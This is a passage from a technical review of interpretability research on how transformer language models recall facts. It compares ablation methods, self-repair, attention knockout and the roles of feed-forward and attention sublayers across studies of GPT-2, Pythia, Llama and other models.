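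Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the component's information "deletion" and the harm done by the inserted value "spoofing". Only deletion measures what the component contributed. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

Any replacement that is independent of the prompt deletes all of the component's information about it. If two such replacements have different costs, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant with the lowest cost:

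a* = the vector a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a

The loss measures how far the model's predictions move from its normal ones. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, searches for a*, the constant with the lowest average loss. Zero and mean ablation also insert a constant, so their average loss can't be lower than that of a*. Resampling can't have a lower average loss either, because its loss is an average over the losses of many constants. This argument doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt.

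Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance on factual prompts that share an answer. If half the landmarks in the dataset are in Paris, for example, the best constant may favour "Paris".

### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson compared the methods on the sentences with two names, in which GPT-2 small has to pick the right one. They ablated each attention head and feed-forward sublayer separately. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation, 17.7% of the increase under resampling and 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation. If their argument is right, spoofing caused most of the increase that the three older methods measured.

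The ranking of components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they chose as the reference because a matched prompt causes little spoofing. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The choice of ablation method also affected how Li and Janson judged a whole circuit. They ablated everything outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size found by search had a 29% lower loss. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. The hand-built circuit therefore looks nearly as good as possible under optimal ablation, but far from it under the other methods.

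Li and Janson applied the same idea to causal tracing in GPT-2 XL by replacing the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a fitted constant instead of adding noise. This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, whereas noise lowered it to 12.3%. They then restored the attention outputs of five consecutive layers at a time at the answer position. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, about twice the peak of 20.2% with noise. In windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8% on their own.

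With the new corruption, the late attention site stayed where Meng and colleagues had found it and stood out more. In Zhang and Nanda's test, swapping the subject made the feed-forward peak stand out less. Changing the corruption can therefore strengthen one part of the usual account and weaken another.

Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used zero ablation to test whether the components that matter for a task are specific to it, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. They compared the effects of removing large sets of components, which is easier than measuring how much one sublayer contributes.

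### Controls of matched size

Removing a tenth of a model's components is likely to damage it whichever ones are removed, so a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret without a control ablation of the same size.

Li and Subramani built such controls for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every head and feed-forward sublayer from gradients and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They removed the circuit and, separately, a random set from outside it with the same number of heads and feed-forward sublayers:

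necessity = [accuracy(control removed) − accuracy(circuit removed)] / accuracy(nothing removed)

Removing a task's own circuit clearly lowered accuracy on five of the six tasks, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points, or 5.4 points with a second way of scoring the components. The circuits largely shared the same feed-forward sublayers. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward sublayers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit.

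Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific: removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on it far more than removing another task's circuit. However, few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. If removing a whole feed-forward sublayer stops a model from answering "Seattle", that sublayer may be necessary for everything the model does, so researchers also have to test the removal on unrelated tasks.

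Matching the control can be difficult. In the two Gemma 2 models, one scoring method gave circuits that were 93.5% and 98.5% feed-forward sublayers. Each model has only 26 of these sublayers, so probably too few remained outside the circuit for a well-matched control.

The size of the change to the residual stream matters as well as the number of components ablated. Mean ablation adds the component's average output minus its actual output to the stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any vector of that length. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* by adding the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but is unrelated to what the component computed.

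The experiment used image classifiers and 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with Mamba blocks, the real and shuffled ablations reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The average difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention to move information between positions, some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones, so the test can detect lost content. MambaVision also had less content to detect, since removing a single block reduced its accuracy by at most 0.34 points on average.

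MambaVision was several times more sensitive to a change of a given size at the points where attention blocks add their output than at the points where Mamba blocks do. The attention blocks always come later within a stage, so depth may explain this difference better than attention does. Comparing feed-forward and attention sublayers in a language model could be misleading in a similar way if one kind produces longer vectors or adds them at more sensitive points.

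### The hydra effect

A component may contribute to an answer even if removing it has little effect, because later components may make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact and a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measures each sublayer's direct contribution, at the answer position, to the logit of the model's top token. It also measures how much that logit falls when the sublayer's output is replaced with outputs from 15 other prompts. One would expect the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

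To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later sublayer's direct contribution again in the ablated run. In one example, removing the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the attention sublayer in layer 20 contribute much more than usual. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that some late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

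Both changes hide the loss, but only the hydra effect involves a backup. In the other change, later sublayers have less to erase because the ablated output is gone, as with the erasing heads in Janiak and colleagues' small model.

Compensation by attention sublayers and reduced erasure by feed-forward sublayers together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the two effects were strongest. Compensation matched the loss most closely at layer 23, where the relationship between them explained 92% of the variance. Attention sublayers contributed more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from feed-forward sublayers erasing less.

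Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could make the model better at working with parts missing. But the Chinchilla model also compensates for removed parts, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Self-repair of single heads

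Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and after the removal of a single head. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers replaced heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text in several families of models, using a million tokens for most of them. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The models compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but this self-repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the change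 in the logit had no clear relation to what the head had contributed. Multiplying the measured effect of every ablation by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for self-repair.

### The part played by normalisation

Some of this repair needs no response from any later head or neuron, because removing a head usually lowers the scale that the final normalisation divides by, which amplifies the rest of the stream. If the scale falls from S to S′, the head's direct contribution is DE and nothing else changes, then

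change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in DE)

For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it might shrink the scale by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The change in scale adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to the logit and the removal subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is often smaller than the logit itself. If the logit for "Seattle" is 3 higher than the logit for "Portland", the change in scale adds back only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 to the difference. Measuring the logit difference therefore avoids much of this kind of repair when the two answers have similar logits.

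For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda also examined a head in the last layer of the same model, where only normalisation can cause repair. Zero-ablating that head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

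In many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Rushing and Nanda calculated this after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat it as a rough indication. They also describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, so it's safer to conclude only that normalisation contributes substantially to self-repair.

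### Neurons that stop erasing

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward sublayer. These neurons normally lower the logit that the head raises, and they lower it less when the head is missing. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward sublayers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

The neurons that repaired most differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for more than 16% of tokens. This makes it hard to disable the repair in advance, because researchers would have to find a new set of neurons for each prompt.

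Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may follow from how models build up a prediction. If each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream, a later head can make a change that an earlier head failed to make. In the task with two names, the backup heads started copying names when researchers gave them the stream that the main copying heads normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, and the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation is just arithmetic.

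Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Feed-forward sublayers seem to do most of the correcting.

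They then changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling it made the next layer's output point more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing it completely could reverse the next layer's output, so that it pointed in the same direction as the missing one, which looks like compensation. They caution that complete removal puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this reversal may have a separate cause. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so ablation results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how ablation affects newer models.

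### One head with three scores

The effects described so far can give one head three different scores. Ignoring normalisation, suppose head A reads the subject and adds 3 to the logit difference. A later feed-forward sublayer reads A's output and adds 2. A backup head does nothing while A is active, but adds 4 if A is missing and the subject is intact.

| Run | Head A | Feed-forward sublayer | Backup head | Logit difference |
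|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Subject corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject corrupted, A restored | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Direct logit attribution gives A a score of 3, which is its direct contribution to the answer's logit. Restoring A in the corrupted run raises the logit by 5, because the feed-forward sublayer also responds to A's restored output. Ablating A lowers the logit by only 1, because the backup head still receives the uncorrupted subject and compensates for more than A's direct contribution.

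Rushing and Nanda's formula gives a self-repair of −1 − (−3) = 2. The backup head added 4, but a drop of 2 in the feed-forward sublayer's contribution cancelled half of that, so the self-repair value can be modest even when one component responds strongly.

Ablating components one at a time would also rank them misleadingly. Removing the feed-forward sublayer lowers the logit difference by 2, so it looks twice as important as A, even though it adds nothing without A. Removing the backup head alone has no effect, but removing it together with A lowers the logit difference by 5, to zero. To discover this, researchers have to ablate pairs or measure how the later components change after each ablation.

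### Disagreement without self-repair

Patching and ablation can disagree even if no component reacts to the intervention. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for a simplified model in which each component adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. Let c(x) be the amount a component adds to the score on prompt x. Then

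change from patching = c(donor) − c(receiver)

change from ablation = −c(receiver)

The donor prompt supplies the activation, and the receiver prompt is the one on which researchers insert or remove it. Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while ablation measures how much the component contributes on one. Neither measurement limits how large or small the other can be.

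We can restate an example from Khemais's proof with two landmarks. Let the score be the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris". Two components each add 1 on a Space Needle prompt and −0.5 on an Eiffel Tower prompt, and nothing else affects the score. The model scores −1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and correctly answers "Paris".

If we patch either component from the Space Needle prompt, the score rises by 1.5 to 0.5 and the answer becomes "Seattle". If we set either component to zero, the score rises only to −0.5 and the answer stays "Paris". The model can still give the correct answer with one component removed because the two are redundant, even though neither changes to compensate for the loss of the other.

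The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation measures the output's effect relative to zero, and mean ablation measures it relative to the component's average output. Counterfactual ablation, which here would replace the output with one from the Space Needle prompt, is the same intervention as the patch.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Patching the first feed-forward sublayer's output recovered slightly more than the full difference between two prompts (median 1.043, where 1 is full recovery) and changed the top answer in 85% of cases. With the same sublayer ablated, the model still answered 57% of the prompts correctly. The search had found no other component that could change the answer alone, so this is a better example of the difference between contrast and level than of redundancy. The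 ablation was also partial, removing only the directions that distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

In large models, redundancy and self-repair can occur together, and some facts may have several redundant paths through the layers. If the loss rises only slightly after ablation, we can't tell from that alone whether redundancy or self-repair is responsible.

### Removing feed-forward and attention sublayers together

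Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared the two kinds of sublayer on factual answers. They were looking for a signal that could help a model avoid false statements, and they tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find the layers that matter most, they used questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA that the model had answered correctly, set the feed-forward outputs in seven consecutive layers to zero, and calculated

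score = log P(answer, normal model) − log P(answer, ablated model)

They moved the window four layers at a time, starting at layer 8 because the earliest layers affect language processing in general. The score peaked at layers 12 to 18 in Llama and Qwen, though less distinctly in Qwen, and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral.

They then repeated the test with attention sublayers and both kinds at once. The last column below shows how much more the ablation affected factual tokens, such as names and numbers, than function words such as "the".

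| Sublayers set to zero | Score | Gap between factual tokens and function words |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

If the logarithms are natural, removing the feed-forward sublayers made the answer about 15,000 times less likely, and removing the attention sublayers made it about 47 times less likely. If the effects were independent, the score for removing both would be the sum of the two separate scores, about 13.4. It was 8.437, lower than the score for removing the feed-forward sublayers alone.

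Overlap could explain why removing attention as well does no further damage. If the feed-forward sublayers no longer supply a fact, attention can't carry it anywhere. Overlap doesn't explain why the joint ablation did less damage than removing the feed-forward sublayers alone, but spoofing might. When only the feed-forward sublayers are removed, the attention sublayers in the window still read a damaged stream and may pass on misleading information. Removing the attention sublayers too would stop this. Ryu and colleagues conclude only that the effects are "not simply additive". Researchers therefore can't use the two separate scores to divide the credit for an answer between feed-forward and attention sublayers.

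The higher score for feed-forward sublayers fits the view that they supply facts, and the small effect on function words shows that the ablation did not damage every prediction equally. But function words are often easy to guess from the words around them, so their predictions may survive damage that has nothing to do with facts. Zero ablation is also the method most prone to spoofing, and the comparison doesn't control for the size of the vectors removed. Because the comparison doesn't single out a token position, it can't show whether the feed-forward sublayers mattered at the subject or at the answer position.

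Ryu and colleagues also examined answers that contained errors. Removing the same feed-forward sublayers caused unusually large drops in probability more often for the false tokens than for the others. A model can therefore depend on these layers just as heavily when its output is false, so the size of the drop gives no simple way to separate true statements from false ones.

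## How feed-forward and attention sublayers share the work of recall

Unlike Ryu and colleagues, Geva and colleagues examined the token positions separately in their 2023 study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They described recall as three steps. Early feed-forward sublayers add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the answer position. Finally, attention heads at the answer position extract the right attribute, their term for the object of a fact. Later studies support the first step better than the last.

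### Attention knockout

Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything that "Needle" contributes to the prediction at "downtown" must pass through them. Geva and colleagues block that route with a method called attention knockout. They set the attention scores for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity in every head over several consecutive layers, so the resulting attention weights are zero.

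When attention to one token is blocked, the remaining weights still add up to one. If a head gives "Needle" a weight of 0.6, "The" 0.3 and "downtown" 0.1, blocking "Needle" raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. A drop in the answer's probability may therefore come partly from the extra weight on those two tokens, and not only from missing information about the landmark.

When Geva and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation's effect peaked first even in prompts that mention the relation before the subject, although in those prompts it spread over more layers.

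Within the subject, the last token mattered most. Blocking the answer position in GPT-2 from attending to that token typically reduced the predicted answer's probability by 50–100%, while blocking attention to all the other subject tokens usually left the prediction unchanged.

Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt harms these models whatever that token is. The subject comes first in many prompts, so part of the effect of blocking it comes from its position. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but both peaks remained.

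Attention knockout can also miss an indirect route. In an early layer, information could move from "Needle" to "in", and then from "in" to "downtown". Blocking the direct connection between "Needle" and "downtown" in later layers would not stop it. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time to reduce this problem.

### What the subject's state contains

To find out what attention heads could read at the last subject token, Geva and colleagues decoded its state with the logit lens and compared the result with a list of related words. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that mentioned the subject by its exact name, and collected their tokens, leaving out common words and very short tokens. The lists averaged over 1,000 tokens. They then calculated

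attributes rate = share of the state's top 50 tokens that are on the subject's list

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was well above the rate at other positions. The rate was much lower for the embeddings of the name's tokens. Even the best embedding in each name averaged only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

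The rate measures association rather than knowledge. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, so the rate may rise partly because information becomes easier to decode. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate still rises in the last few layers, where the lens works best.

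They then tested which sublayers supply the related words by setting sublayer outputs to zero at the last subject token only, ten consecutive layers at a time, and measuring the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing early feed-forward outputs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The result fits the early site that Meng and colleagues found with causal tracing, but gives a larger role to sublayers below the middle of the model.

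Zero ablation may exaggerate the difference, because a state without ten early feed-forward outputs may be useless to later layers for any task. The 88% drop shows that the related words depend on these sublayers, but not that the sublayers' weights store the facts. Attention is also needed at this position, to carry information from "Space" to "Needle".

### Looking up athletes' sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the lookup at the level of single neurons. They chose a narrow task in which Pythia-2.8B had to name the sport (baseball, basketball or American football) that each of 1,500 athletes plays. A first name or surname alone usually doesn't determine the sport, so the model has to combine them.

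The second post in the series, by the same Google DeepMind team, divides the process into three parts. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the tokens of the name at the name's last token. Feed-forward sublayers in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined tokens into a state that represents the sport. Several attention heads, especially one in layer 16, then carry the sport to the answer position.

To test this description, the team replaced the later part of the model with a fixed linear calculation, built from the weights of the layer 16 head and the unembedding vectors of the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed all the text before the name and replaced attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. Accuracy still reached 94% when they kept enough feed-forward sublayers, and 85% when they stopped at layer 6. The model therefore looks up an athlete's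 sport when it reads the name, even if nothing in the text suggests the sport will matter. This strongly supports the first step that Geva and colleagues proposed.

The team had less success in explaining how the five feed-forward sublayers do the lookup. In the third post, the Google DeepMind researchers write that they mostly failed at this. Their first hypothesis was that single neurons recognise a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" directly from the tokens and add the facts about that person. To test it, they measured how strongly a neuron responds to the combination beyond its response to each name:

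excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(other first name, Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) + f(other first name, other surname)

Here f is the neuron's average activation on names of that kind. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of 0. One that has an activation of 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for everyone else has an excess of 1. In the median case, combining the names within the neurons that send the sport to the layer 16 head accounted for only about 23% of the total effect, so much of the combining had happened in earlier layers. Under the hypothesis, those neurons would have combined the names themselves.

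The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated.

Their second hypothesis was that early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and that later layers look up the code. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the early layers. But a trained classifier could already identify the sport from the combined name tokens about half the time, compared with a third by chance, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers. The researchers rejected the strict version of this hypothesis but could not rule out a weaker one in which early layers do some of the encoding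 and some of the lookup.

One informative neuron, in layer 5, is more active for baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on these players from 0.167 to 0.284, and replacing it with zero raised the loss to 0.559. The neuron also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", so baseball is only part of its function.

The lookup may have little structure to discover, since a name gives few clues to an athlete's sport and the model has to memorise each athlete separately. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They built feed-forward sublayers to store chosen facts instead of searching for structure in an existing lookup.

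### Extraction by attention heads

By the time information leaves the subject position, the state there contains many words related to the subject, and the model needs only one of them. To test whether attention selects that word, Geva and colleagues decoded each attention sublayer's output at the answer position and checked whether the top token matched the model's final answer. They called a match an extraction event. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

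| Sublayer and condition | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Feed-forward, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention outputs matched the answer about twice as often as feed-forward outputs did, and these matches depended on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. The attribute's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent word from it. They still depended on the enrichment, because the extraction rate fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave later attention sublayers the subject's states from early layers.

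The test counts a sublayer only if its output alone ranks the answer first, so two sublayers that each slightly favour "Seattle" could produce the answer together without the test recording an extraction event for either.

Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the heads' weights. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a score for every pair of tokens. The score estimates how much the head would promote the second token when it attends to the first. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the attribute among its top ten tokens for some part of the subject's name. One head in GPT-2 linked "iPod" to "Apple". The mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model.

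This complicates the view that only feed-forward sublayers store facts, but it covers a minority of cases. In the others, the heads may have read out information that feed-forward sublayers had already supplied. Some of the mappings are also generalisations about names. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese", which would often give the right nationality without any knowledge of the person. Saynova and colleagues showed that CounterFact prompts do not exclude such shortcuts.

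### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that the sublayers divide the work differently at the answer position. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one example of a country and its capital and then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens decoded the state at the answer position as "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and as "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward sublayer in layer 19 caused this change.

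The title refers to word2vec, a method from 2013 that represents words as vectors. In its vector space, the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for different countries. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the layer 19 output works this way. They saved the output from one prompt and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs of the last six layers in a run on unrelated text, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The text primed the model to continue with "China" but contained nothing about capitals.

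The saved vector moved the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and into first place for 21.3% of countries. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which the researchers attribute to weak associations between some countries and their capitals. A vector for capitalising words put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and one for forming the past tense did so in 7.8%. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities.

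According to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), much of the information in a model's states is about spelling and other things besides meaning, and this kind of arithmetic works only in the part that represents meaning. A vector saved whole, as in the 2023 experiment, may therefore include information that interferes with the result.

The switch did not occur for every kind of fact. Merullo and colleagues looked for it in three relations where many subjects can share an answer, including a person's nationality and a country's official language. On average, the subject never became prominent at the answer position before the answer appeared.

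The intermediate step of decoding to "Poland" also disappeared when the prompt contained the answer. If an earlier sentence stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the state decoded directly to "Warsaw" from layer 16. Merullo and colleagues then removed feed-forward sublayers, starting from the top of the model. In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 of them lowered accuracy by 73%, to 1%, on a task whose answer was not in the prompt. Accuracy fell by only 17% on a version where the model could copy the answer from the prompt.

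Those BLOOM figures come from questions about the colours of objects, and the two versions differ only in whether the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown". They show that late feed-forward sublayers help to transform a word, but capitalising a word is not factual recall. The pattern was similar for questions about capital cities in all six models tested, but stating the answer in those prompts also makes the task much easier, which could by itself make a model more resistant to damage.

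### How far the two accounts agree

The two studies agree more than their headline claims suggest, partly because they describe feed-forward sublayers at different positions. Geva and colleagues found the enrichment at the last subject token in early layers, while Merullo and colleagues found the switch at the answer position, about two thirds of the way through the model. A model could use both mechanisms on one prompt.

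The prompts also differ. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a worked example and studied relations in which each subject has its own answer. CounterFact consists of statements and includes many relations in which subjects share answers, such as the sport a person plays. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when the model cannot enrich the subject first, attention copies its plain name and later feed-forward sublayers have to convert that name into the answer.

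The methods also favour different mechanisms. Suppose a feed-forward sublayer adds the same vector o whatever the country. Ignoring normalisation and the response of later layers, it changes the choice between two capitals by

change in [logit(Warsaw) − logit(Beijing)] = (u_Warsaw − u_Beijing) · o

The right-hand side doesn't contain the country, so the change is the same after "Poland" as after "China". The vector can raise capitals above countries, but the preference for Warsaw over Beijing has to come from the rest of the state, most of which attention may have supplied. Before the switch, the logit lens shows "Poland" in first place, which hides that "Warsaw" may already rank above every other capital.

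A test for extraction events has the opposite weakness. The shared vector decodes to the same words for every country, so by itself it would rarely match the right capital, even if the model needs it to answer. The 31.3% for feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 XL could therefore be too low. In a normal run, though, the layer 19 output may also include a part specific to Poland, which reusing one saved vector cannot measure.

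The studies still conflict over what attention brings to the answer position. Merullo and colleagues report that it brings the subject's name, while Geva and colleagues report that it usually brings the answer. Neither group ran its test on the other's prompts, and their main results come from GPT-2 models of different sizes.

### Many weak contributions

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda measured what each part of the model adds directly to the answer's logit at the answer position. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and worked mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found four sources of these direct contributions.

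Subject heads get most of their contribution from the subject's tokens and promote facts about the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads get most of theirs from the relation's tokens and promote many possible answers, such as the names of countries. Mixed heads do both. Feed-forward sublayers at the answer position also promote many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one. The researchers classed a head as a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

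With made-up numbers, the contributions might add up as follows:

| Source | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Feed-forward sublayers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The total of the rows singles out "Italy", though no row is enough alone. The model's real output had the same mixture of near misses, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

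Across the dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward sublayers 30%, excluding several components that lowered it. To avoid self-repair, the researchers ablated only the direct path from each source to the logits. On the prompts about countries, this raised the loss by 250% for subject heads, 710% for relation heads, 375% for mixed heads and 207% for feed-forward sublayers. The balance depends on the relation. On the prompts about the main nutrient in a food, ablating relation heads raised the loss by only 11%.

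The 30% figure includes only direct contributions, so it excludes the enrichment at the subject that the subject heads rely on. It is unrelated to the 31.3% figure for extraction events, which is a share of prompts.

These results cast doubt on the third step proposed by Geva and colleagues, in which the model uses the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's state. Subject heads usually extracted the same attributes regardless of the relation in the prompt. For example, one head still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for attributes related to countries.

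The additive account can also explain the knockout results. If the answer position can't attend to the relation, it loses the boost that relation heads give to every country. "Italy" then becomes less likely and may no longer be the top token of any attention output, even if no head used the relation to search the subject's state.

The division between heads was less clean in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, where some relation heads promoted the correct sport while reading only from the relation's tokens. When the researchers blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, one such head promoted sports in general instead. The sport had reached the relation's tokens in an earlier layer. Blocking only the answer position from attending to the subject would miss this indirect route.

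### Facts that contradict the prompt

The balance between feed-forward and attention sublayers changes again when the prompt suggests a wrong answer. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) used CounterFact to build 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases.

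At the answer position, attention sublayers favoured the false answer more than feed-forward sublayers did. A single attention sublayer raised the false answer's logit relative to the real answer's by up to about 1.4, compared with about 0.75 for a feed-forward sublayer. The last attention sublayer was the only one that clearly favoured the real answer, by about 0.8.

Two attention heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of all the contributions in favour of the real answer, "Apple" in this example, but that does not mean they recalled the fact. Both attended to the false word, "Google", and worked mainly by lowering its logit. They did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of real answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to about 50%.

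Ortu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening three attention heads raised the share of factual answers from 30% to 50%. If they had measured only the logit difference, they could have mistaken suppression of the competing answer for recall of the factual one.

### Two positions, two answers

The roles of attention and feed-forward sublayers differ between the last subject token and the answer position. At the last subject token, attention in the first layers gathers the parts of the name, and then mainly feed-forward sublayers retrieve facts about the subject. At the answer position, attention supplies most of the subject-specific information, while feed-forward sublayers promote answers of the right kind and sometimes appear to complete the step from a country to its capital.

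How often they complete that step is still unclear. Researchers could test this by splitting each feed-forward output at the answer position into an average over all subjects and a remainder. If the remainder made "Warsaw" more likely after Poland and "Beijing" more likely after China, the sublayer would be adding information specific to the country. If only the average affected the answer, the choice of city would have to come from elsewhere in the model.

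## Whether the findings hold in newer models

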